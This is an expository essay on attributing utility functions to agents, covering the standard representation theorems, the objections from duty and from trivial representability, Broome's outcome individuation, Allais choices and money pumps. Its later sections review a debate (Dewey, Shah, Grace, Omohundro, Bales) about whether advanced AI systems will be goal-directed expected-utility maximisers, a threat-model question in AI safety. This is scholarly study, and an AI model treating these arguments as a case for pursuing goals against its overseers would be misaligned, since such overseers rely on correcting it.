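# Attributing utility functions to agents: the objections from duty and from cheap representation

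## What does it mean to say that an agent has a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent likes better. Utility functions are central to decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind choices and how an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences fit together. On the standard account, a rational agent facing uncertainty picks the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, which in most of the literature means an individual person.

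It is unclear what we learn about an agent from the claim that it maximises utility. The claim might describe a pattern in the agent's behaviour, what the agent wants, or the mental states that cause it to act. Critics object that almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so the claim is nearly uninformative. They also object that it misdescribes people who keep a promise or refuse to kill because they think it is their duty, whatever the results. Much of the dispute depends on what the mathematics of utility establishes, which is less than the word "utility" suggests.

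### Preferences and ordinal utility

Decision theory starts from preference, a comparison between two options. The notation A ≼ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to. It may be a simple prize or a complete history of everything an agent does and observes, and the mathematics does not settle how much detail to include. The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains that the statistician Leonard Savage wanted a description of an outcome to cover "everything that might happen to the person". James Joyce, a later decision theorist, proposed that a description is too thin if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without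 it. The freedom to choose how outcomes are described causes much of the trouble with attributing utility functions to agents, though it seems harmless in textbook problems.

Suppose an agent can compare any two options and its comparisons never run in a circle. Then, if there are finitely many options, a theorist can line them up from worst to best and number them accordingly. The result is an ordinal utility function u, for which u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 900.

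Ordinal numbers are therefore useless for evaluating gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. If the 5 is renumbered as 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, which favours the second gamble.

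### Three prizes and a lottery

To compare gambles, a theorist needs a cardinal utility function, in which the sizes of the differences between the numbers matter as well as their order. The standard way to construct one, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to ask which lotteries the agent prefers.

Suppose an agent ranks three holidays, in Amsterdam (A), Bangkok (B) and Cardiff (C), as A ≺ B ≺ C. We offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent, which happens at 3/4. If we set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and this lottery, u(B) = 3/4. If the agent had instead been indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was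 1/10, u(B) would have been 0.1, only slightly above the utility of Amsterdam.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Every number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and Thoma notes that all permissible scales share such ratios of differences. They don't share a zero point, so it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers could both put Bangkok at 3/4 even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of the three cities.

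The calculation took it for granted that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that quantity is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea of valuing lotteries by a probability-weighted average to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about gambling, in which the quantity to average was money. That rule soon led to a puzzle. A lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected payout, since every term adds another 50 cents, yet few people would pay much for a ticket. Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that people should average the satisfaction that wealth brings, which grows more and more slowly as they get richer. Utility in his sense was a quantity of satisfaction,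 and the word still suggests such a quantity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from preferences and derived the numbers from them.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write {pA, (1−p)C} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
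- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Preferences do not run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p greater than 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into both options leaves their order alone.

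Each of these can be disputed. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare, for instance, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies that the agent would accept some gamble containing any given outcome, however bad, if the risk were small enough. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

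The theorem is that, for a finite set of basic outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M). If u meets this condition, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

The proof generalises the holiday example. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By Continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By Independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a lottery between just the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected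 utility. An agent who prefers the best outcome to the worst will want that chance to be as high as possible.

The theorem's conclusion is that a function u with the right shape exists. The argument doesn't assume that the agent calculates anything, that u measures pleasure, or even that the agent has heard of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it is legitimate to compute.

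### Savage's theorem

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up, the probabilities are given with the lotteries, as in roulette, but most choices come without given probabilities. In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) uses the example of someone with an appointment who can walk and be a little late, or take a bus and be early in light traffic but very late in heavy traffic. Suppose walking has a utility of −1 in either case, and the bus has a utility of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If the probability of heavy traffic is one half, the bus has an expected utility of −0.5 and is the better choice. Walking becomes better once that probability rises above two thirds. The traveller has to rely on their own beliefs for the probability of heavy traffic.

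Savage showed in 1954 how to recover both beliefs and desires from preferences. He separated states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which the agent cares about, and treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Preferences over acts can reveal beliefs. For example, suppose an agent can choose to win a prize it wants either if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. If the agent prefers to bet on heads, and does not care about the coin for its own sake, then it presumably thinks heads more likely. From six axioms on preferences over acts, one of them a close relative of Independence, Savage derived a single probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes, with u again unique up to a positive multiplier and a constant. The agent prefers whichever act f has the higher value of Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), the sum over all states s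 of the state's probability times the utility of the outcome f assigns to it.

Decision theorists call results of this form representation theorems, because they show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that produces a miserable wet stroll even when it does not rain.

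### Three readings

The theorems do not specify what the numbers stand for, and theorists read "has a utility function" in at least three ways. An example from *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) helps to distinguish them. Franz leaves his office and buys a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist attributes to him a utility function that ranks coffee high and a belief that Starbucks has coffee and the office has none.

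On the most minimal reading, the economist has only summarised Franz's choices. This is the view in revealed preference theory, where preference is just a pattern in choices. Franz's preferences are then automatically complete, because he always ends up choosing something. Dietrich and List cite the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as recent and radical defenders, who hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. However, if utility merely restates what Franz chooses, it cannot explain what causes him to choose it, as *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out.

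On a more generous reading, the utility function is part of an interpretation of Franz as a whole. Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs through the choices they lead to, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed this idea into a general account of how to interpret another person. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything the person does, and can treat an occasional lapse as a mistake. Buchak describes someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50%, but one day leaves it at home although rain is almost certain. She proposes finding the coherent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones and deriving the beliefs and desires from that set. Forgetting the umbrella then counts as a mistake. On the austere reading, it is one more choice that the summary has to include, and there may be no utility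 function over the original outcomes that fits all the choices.

On the most committed reading, utilities are psychological states that help to cause choices. Franz's desire for coffee made him go out, and the function u describes that desire and its strength. Dietrich and List defend a view like this and compare mental states with electrons, which physicists take to be real although they cannot observe them directly. *Realism and representations in decision theory* describes the disagreement as one about the direction of explanation. Realists hold that the mental states the numbers stand for explain the preferences, whereas those who construct the numbers from preferences hold that the structure of the preferences explains the numbers.

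The readings can overlap. Buchak mentions functionalists, who hold that a utility is psychologically real but partly constituted by its role in a person's preferences. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically regard utilities as real, while economists regard them as mere representations. He thinks the psychological reading is better for describing people, but the behavioural one is indispensable for telling them how to choose. Not all philosophers favour the psychological reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even theorists who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should give "preference" a behavioural meaning.

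Attributing certain utilities or values to an agent means claiming that it really has them, which goes beyond saying that those utilities fit its choices. The austere reading doesn't allow this further claim, but making it is the purpose of the other two readings.

### Consequentialism, duty and constraint

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on the states of affairs it brings about. Consequentialists specify which states of affairs are good in themselves, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, and hold that the right choice is whichever produces the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they generally add that everyone has reason to promote this good, no matter whose actions bring it about. Some count the keeping of duties as one of the goods, but they are still consequentialists because they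 ask people to bring about as much duty-keeping in the world as possible.

A duty is a moral requirement to do or not to do something. Deontologists hold that an act is right because it conforms to such a requirement, and that each person must obey the requirement rather than maximise obedience to it. Duties can also belong to particular people, such as the obligations parents have to their own children that strangers do not share. Someone acts from duty when their reason for acting is the requirement itself, not an outcome the act is meant to secure.

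A constraint is a duty not to do a certain kind of act even when doing it would have better results. In the standard example, a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save them. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist must approve of killing the healthy patient, but a constraint against killing forbids it. The constraint applies even when one killing would prevent several others, because on the deontologist's view, as *Duty and Doubt* describes it, a person must attend to their own wrongdoing first. Absolutism is the stronger view that some constraints hold however good the results of breaking them would be.

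### Two separate objections

The objection from cheap representation is that a utility description is always available. If an agent's preferences seem to break an axiom, a theorist can describe the outcomes in finer detail until the conflict disappears. A representation is cheap if it would have been available whatever the agent did, so we learn nothing about a particular agent by learning that it has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports the worry that expected utility theory, understood this way, is "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality. The objection uses no moral premise and applies to agents whether or not they act from moral motives.

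The objection from duty is that a utility function misdescribes some agents. Expected utility theory ranks acts by the utilities of their outcomes, but the surgeon who refuses to kill either does not compare outcomes or does not decide on that basis. This objection presupposes that a utility description is substantial enough to be false.

So the two objections bear differently on the two readings of "utility function". If a utility function only summarises choices, the surgeon's reasons are irrelevant, and the question is whether any choices could have failed to fit such a summary. If it names the states that cause choices, the surgeon's reasons matter a great deal, and finding a function that fits the choices does not show that those states exist. The usual reply to the objection from duty also makes the objection from cheap representation harder to answer. A theorist can include the act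 of killing in the description of the outcome and give that outcome a very low utility, so that the surgeon counts as a maximiser. But this relies on the same freedom of description that made a utility function so easy to fit.

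## Why can any behaviour be described as maximising utility?

When outcomes are complete histories, they include the agent's own actions, so a theorist can assign the highest utility to whatever the agent does. Daniel Dewey developed this idea into a proof in an early version of *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper about designing artificial agents far more intelligent than people. Dewey wanted to find a pattern of behaviour common to all utility maximisers, but the proof shows that none exists, because every agent is a utility maximiser.

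### Dewey's construction

Think of an agent as a rule that takes in the history so far and returns the next action. The rule covers every situation the agent might meet, including those that never come about. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent's rule gives at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The proof that the agent maximises U takes two lines:

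1. No history has a utility above 1, so no way of behaving has an expected utility above 1.
2. While the agent follows its rule, every history that can come about contains only the actions the rule gives, so the agent's expected utility is 1.

The agent gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, so the probabilities and its beliefs make no difference. An agent with absurd beliefs maximises its U just as surely as a well-informed one, so we can't infer from U what the agent believes.

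A small case makes the function concrete. A light turns red or green, the agent presses a left or a right button, and then the same thing happens once more. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible histories. Suppose the agent's first press is left on red and right on green, and its second press repeats the first, whatever the colour of the second light. Dewey's function for this agent is:

| First light | First press | Second light | Second press | Utility |
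|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | left | red | left | 1 |
| red | left | green | left | 1 |
| green | right | red | right | 1 |
| green | right | green | right | 1 |
| any of the other 12 histories | | | | 0 |

A second agent matches every press to the colour showing at the time. On this function it scores 1 when the two lights have the same colour and 0 when they differ. If the four pairs of colours are equally likely, its expected utility is 1/2, against 1 for the agent that repeats itself. But each of the 64 ways to play this game has its own function on which it scores 1 and the other 63 score less, so the higher score here doesn't make repeating the better policy.

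The construction also works for an agent that seems irrational. Suppose an agent holds item A and pays a cent to swap it for B, then a cent to swap B for C, then a cent to swap C for A. It now holds A again and is three cents poorer. No utility function over the three items fits these choices, since it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together imply u(A) > u(A).

The difficulty disappears when utility is assigned to histories. The agent could accept or refuse each of the three offers, so there are eight possible histories. Dewey's function gives 1 to the history in which the agent accepts all three and 0 to the other seven, so the agent gets the highest utility it could have had. The lost cents don't lower its utility, because this function does not depend on money. Unless there is a limit on how finely a theorist may describe outcomes, trading in a circle is as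 good an example of maximising utility as any other behaviour.

### The constant function

An even simpler function gives every history the same number, say 7. Any behaviour then has an expected utility of 7 and so maximises expected utility, and the theorist can assign the function without observing the agent. The function describes an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, and such an agent trivially satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

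Excluding constant functions on the ground that they express no preference would not exclude Dewey's function, which ranks the agent's own behaviour above the alternatives. The two kinds of function coincide for some agents that act at random. If an agent tosses a coin before each action, its rule does not give a single action. The natural fix is to assign 1 to every history made up of actions the agent had some chance of taking, so that the agent still scores 1 for certain. But if the agent has some chance of taking any action at any point, every history is assigned 1 and the function is constant.

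### Fitting the past and predicting the next choice

To write down Dewey's function, a theorist has to know what the agent would do in every situation, so the function adds nothing to what they can already predict. A theorist who has seen only part of the agent's behaviour can write down many functions that fit it, and these functions imply different behaviour in other situations.

Suppose the agent that has just traded in a circle is offered B for A a second time. One utility function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent accepts every offer. Another assigns 1 to the history in which it accepts the first three offers and refuses all later ones. Both functions fit the three trades so far, but an agent maximising the first will accept the new offer, while an agent maximising the second will refuse it. With ten more offers to come, the agent can continue in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and for each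 of them there is a function that fits both the first three trades and that continuation. Knowing only that the agent maximises some utility function therefore gives no reason to expect one continuation rather than another.

By contrast, the claim that an agent wants more money rather than less, and otherwise cares only about which item it ends up with, could be false. Such an agent would never accept all three offers if it knew they were coming, because refusing them all would leave it with the same item and three more cents. So if our trader knew what was coming, the claim is false of it. The claim also uses a utility function, but someone restricted that function before looking at the choices, and the restriction makes the claim informative.

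### Shah's argument about advanced AI

The construction became important in a debate about artificial intelligence. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) set out to rebut an argument that goes roughly as follows. An agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Arguments for this claim are called coherence arguments. If an agent is much more intelligent than we are, we should not expect to catch it in such a mistake, since it would have noticed the mistake itself. It will therefore look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

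Shah replied that everything looks like a maximiser of expected utility. His construction gives the agent 1 at each step if it takes the action its rule prescribes and 0 if it takes any other, so an agent that follows the rule scores 1 at every step and any rival scores less. This works only if no action can end the process early, an assumption Dewey's version does not need. Suppose an agent's rule is to switch itself off at the first step and, if it is still on, to wait. Following the rule scores 1 in total, but breaking it once and then waiting for ten steps scores 10. Dewey's function avoids the problem because it assigns 0 to any history that contains a departure from the rule.

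Three of Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a list of randomly generated actions, one for each possible history. All three maximise some expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit them. Yet none of them seems to be trying to achieve anything. They lack goal-directedness, which is the degree to which supposing that a system pursues a goal helps us predict its behaviour. Shah himself relied on intuition instead of defining the term. He concludes that being able to describe an agent as maximising expected utility does not show that it has goals.

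Shah also didn't think it helped to add that the agent is intelligent. An agent might predict the future very accurately without its predictions affecting what it does. He agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from the theorems. He also expected that an agent that explicitly represents a utility function internally would usually pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

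In the same essay, Shah also considers the fear that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. A function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs their toe. This function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. According to Shah, the fear makes sense for functions that are wrong about something important and general, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. These are a small, special subset of all possible utility functions.

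### Replies

The replies mostly do not dispute the construction but question how much follows from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) reduces Shah's case to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts that the conclusion follows but objects that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses Shah's dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. It concludes that Shah is broadly right but that the issue is more complex than he suggested.

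Shah recognised one connection, from having goals to maximising utility. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* assumes that an AI system has goals, and argues that it will come to express them as a utility function and maximise it. But accepting this argument gives no reason to think that a given system has goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah more directly. Grace uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. On this view, coherence arguments can matter without ruling any behaviour out, because they can make some behaviour more probable. For example, an agent that trades in a circle has a reason to change if it notices that it is running out of money and cares about that. Grace's view is compatible with Dewey's proof, which is about what behaviour a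 utility function can fit and not how often agents behave in a particular way.

However, this pressure only affects an agent that cares about what it loses, and the twitching robot loses nothing it cares about by twitching. A defender of Grace's view could answer that the pressure can also come from outside. If developers train a system by scoring it on how much money it has at the end, they will tend to weed out systems that pay to end up back where they started. That is a good reason to expect such a system to have something like a goal. But the reason is the scoring, and Shah had said that the theorems needed to be supplemented by an argument from how people build AI systems.

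### A universal format for agents

Another reply is that a description that fits every agent is useful for that very reason. Tim Tyler argued this in 2010, before Dewey's paper, in the comments under *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. The post argued that utility functions model people poorly, partly because people's preferences are inconsistent and change over time. Tyler answered that anyone can put a wrapper around any model of a person. At each moment the wrapper checks which action the model produces, assigns 1 to that action and 0 to all the others, and then performs the action with the highest utility. The output is the same as before, but the model is now in the same format as a model of any other computable agent. Tyler thought this would help people prove general theorems and compare different kinds of agent, such as humans and machines.

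The post's author asked for an example in which wrapping a model brought a benefit that the model alone did not. Tyler repeated the procedure and the claim that it allowed comparisons, but did not work through an example. Another commenter objected that the wrapped model "enables no predictions", because one has to know which action the agent took before one can say what its utility was.

In the game with the two lights, the functions for the agent that repeats its first press and the agent that matches the colours each give 1 to exactly four histories, and two of these histories are common to both. So the agents behave alike for half of the possible pairs of colours. We could compare any two agents playing the game this way, but we could get the same result by comparing their rules directly. The comparison also covers only what the agents do, so we can't learn from it whether either would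 give up a cent to press the left button. Every departure from an agent's rule gets the same 0, so the function does not distinguish a trivial lapse from a disastrous one.

A theorem that holds for all utility maximisers, whatever their utility functions, would hold for every agent, so it could not help distinguish one agent from another.

The format becomes useful once somebody restricts which functions are allowed. Another commenter in the discussion defended utility functions by citing economics, which predicts that people buy less of a good when its price rises, other things being equal. That prediction assumes that buyers care about the good and about what else their money could buy. A customer who bought more bread whenever its price rose, for no further reason, would count against those assumptions but would still maximise a function of Dewey's kind.

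## Do the axioms of rational choice rule any behaviour out?

Transitivity forbids preferences that run in a circle, and Independence forbids an agent to reverse its preference between two options because the same third option is mixed into both. But an agent can break these axioms only if the same outcome appears in more than one comparison. Checking an agent's preferences therefore requires first deciding when two outcomes are the same, which philosophers call the individuation of outcomes. If every outcome is a complete history, as in Dewey's construction, nothing the agent does can break an axiom. Everyday descriptions are much coarser and often leave out something the agent cares about, in which case it seems reasonable to split an outcome in two.

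### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome gave the standard example in 1991. Maurice can visit Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. He prefers home to Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering he prefers mountaineering, since he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. Going to Rome instead of the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, only as cultured. So his preferences run in a circle:

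home ≺ mountaineering ≺ Rome ≺ home.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, remarks that it is not easy to call Maurice irrational once he has explained himself. The usual way to reconcile him with Transitivity is to split "home" into staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains. Maurice likes the former best of all and the latter least. His ranking is now

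home, having refused the mountains ≺ mountaineering ≺ Rome ≺ home, having refused Rome,

and the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are an ordinal utility function for it.

This seems a fair description of what Maurice cares about. But the same redescription also works for people who have no such reason for their preferences. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about which shares appear side by side. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's circle disappears as well. If the description of every outcome includes what the agent turned down to get it, each outcome belongs to just one pairwise choice, and no set of such choices can form a circle. Thoma points out that an agent whose outcomes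 never recur cannot reveal a circle in its actions, so we could never observe this kind of irrationality in it.

### The Allais choices

Independence has the same weakness. The best-known evidence against it comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Both choices involve a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes of nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

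| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D has the bigger prize. Yet A and B differ only on the first eleven of the 100 tickets, as do C and D. On those eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. By Independence, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

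To see that no utility function over the three prizes fits both choices, write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for their utilities. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5).

Preferring D to C requires

0.90·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

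0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so expected utility theory does seem to exclude this pattern of choice.

However, someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 goes home with nothing after passing up a certain million, and may regret it bitterly. Someone who picks D and draws ticket 1 never had a certain million to pass up. So let us add a fourth outcome, "nothing, with regret", which occurs only under B. Give plain nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 1.2 and the regretted nothing a utility of −2. Then

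- EU(A) = 1
- EU(B) = 0.01 × (−2) + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.99
- EU(C) = 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- EU(D) = 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

and the agent maximises expected utility by choosing A over B and D over C.

If the other utilities stay as they are, any number below −1 gives the same two choices as −2. Infinitely many utility functions therefore fit the choices when there are four outcomes, although none did when there were three.

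We also cannot settle on one of them by the method that fixed the utility of Bangkok. If the regretted nothing has a utility of −2, the agent should be indifferent between plain nothing and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of $1 million and a 1/3 chance of the regretted nothing, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. But nobody can offer the agent that choice, because the regret comes from having passed up a certain million, and a choice between nothing and this lottery does not include a certain million.

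The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a general tension here in Savage's theory. His version of Independence, the Sure Thing Principle, is plausible only if outcomes include facts such as the agent having given up a safe option. But Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences over every combination of states and outcomes, and the more facts the outcomes include, the more of these combinations make no sense.

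It also matters whether the regret is real. A person might choose A over B because they dislike risk, and feel no special pain on drawing ticket 1. The utilities above would still fit that person's choices but would wrongly attribute regret to them. Some philosophers prefer to change the theory instead. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak holds that people who weigh risk in a way that expected utility theory cannot capture may be perfectly rational. Richard Pettigrew, one of the critics Buchak is answering, thinks that expected utility theory can capture these people's preferences.

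### Which differences count?

Broome's remedy was to restrict how theorists split outcomes. They must treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could justify a preference, and as the same when none could. He also offered a roughly equivalent alternative, in which theorists may split outcomes however they like, but rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference.

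On either version, Herb's preferences are circular again. The return on Fiat shares is the same whether the alternative is Renault or Volkswagen, so Herb has to treat the two Fiat outcomes alike and can't rank one at the top and the other at the bottom. Maurice avoids a circle if refusing the mountains really is cowardly and the cowardice makes staying at home worse. The Allais choices are consistent if and only if it is reasonable to mind having passed up a certain million.

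Under Broome's rule, Transitivity and Independence exclude some behaviour, but only when combined with a judgement about what is worth caring about. Many decision theorists had hoped to avoid such judgements. They follow David Hume in holding that a preference can be irrational only in combination with others. Broome argued that this position is unstable, because a Humean can't tell Maurice or Herb that a difference is too trivial to matter without condemning a single preference. Without such judgements, any pattern of choices counts as rational.

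Broome's own test for splitting an outcome in two is whether the difference affects how good the outcome is. Filipović doubts that anyone can apply this test in unclear cases. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and prefers mountaineering because he would feel silly watching mountains on television after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home" in two, Herb can ask why his hatred of Fiat next to Volkswagen is any worse a reason, since both are unpleasant feelings that depend on the alternative. If it isn't, Maurice can ask why he should give up an option he likes better to satisfy the theory.

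In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tried to defend the Humeans by considering comparisons between options that nobody could actually choose between. On the split description, Maurice prefers home-having-refused-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so Transitivity requires him to prefer home-having-refused-Rome to mountaineering. He can never choose between those two, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means refusing it. But he can imagine the comparison without the cowardice. If he would then rather stay at home, his preferences are consistent. If he would still rather climb, they are circular even after the split, and he is irrational by his own standards.

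Dreier therefore shows that Transitivity demands something of Maurice's state of mind, but it doesn't follow that the axiom limits what he does. Maurice makes the same three choices whether he passes this test or fails it, so an observer would have to ask him to find out which. Filipović adds that the test is too easy, because Herb could have the imagined preferences it calls for and his pattern of investment would look just as circular.

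Philip Pettit (1991) replied that people want a prospect because of its properties, and that one prospect can have some properties they like and others they dislike, as when an evening at the cinema would be fun but would disappoint one's mother. On this view we should describe Maurice's options by the properties he cares about. "Home" is two outcomes for him if he minds being a coward, whether or not he ought to mind. The theorist therefore needs to know Maurice's motives, and Pettit thought that this knowledge has to come from our everyday understanding of other people. He concluded that decision theory cannot do without that understanding. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to discover an agent's values from its choices, because they have to know something about the values before they can analyse the choices.

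Filipović recommends not splitting outcomes at all, and admits that Transitivity is then not a requirement of rationality in every kind of situation. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, also keep the objects of choice fixed, but let the situation affect how a person treats them. They compare the chooser to a balance with arms of unequal length, where each object has a definite mass but the lighter one may tip the scale. Similarly, a person could choose the option with the lower utility because the context favours it. They worry that if an orange next to a pear and an orange next to an apple are different objects, it becomes hard to predict one choice from another. Their own proposal has a similar difficulty, since an observer would need some way to measure how much the context biases a choice, and they leave open whether choices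 alone could provide it.

### Pumping money out of Maurice

A more practical defence of the axioms is that agents who break them lose money. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to accept, that together leave it worse off for certain. Suppose Maurice doesn't think ahead and will pay a dollar to exchange any holiday for one he prefers.

1. Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. A travel agent offers to exchange it for a trip to Rome for a dollar, and he accepts, because he prefers Rome.
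2. The agent offers to take the trip to Rome off his hands for another dollar, so that he can stay at home. He accepts, because he prefers home to Rome.
3. The agent now offers him the original ticket for a third dollar. Staying at home would be cowardly with the mountains on offer, so he accepts.

Maurice has the ticket he started with and is three dollars poorer, and the travel agent can begin again. If he had known what was coming, he would have seen that taking the exchange in step 2 leads to the mountains, which he likes less than Rome, so he would have paid one dollar for Rome and stopped. Theorists have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents who plan ahead.

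Splitting "home" explains all three trades, so the pump need not be independent evidence that Maurice's preferences are defective. When Maurice accepted step 2, he was getting a guiltless day at home. The offer in step 3 turned it into a cowardly one, and he paid a dollar to get out of it. On this account, he lost three dollars because he lacked foresight, not because his ranking was at fault. Filipović makes a similar point, that we can't use money pumps to decide how finely to describe outcomes unless we already assume that the right description mentions only goods that people can exchange.

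### Would a capable agent avoid exploitation?

Writers on artificial intelligence have based a prediction on such pumps. Philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces it to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and rejects the three premises he finds behind it: that an agent which breaks any of the four axioms is open to a pump, that AI systems as capable as humans will not be open to pumps, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

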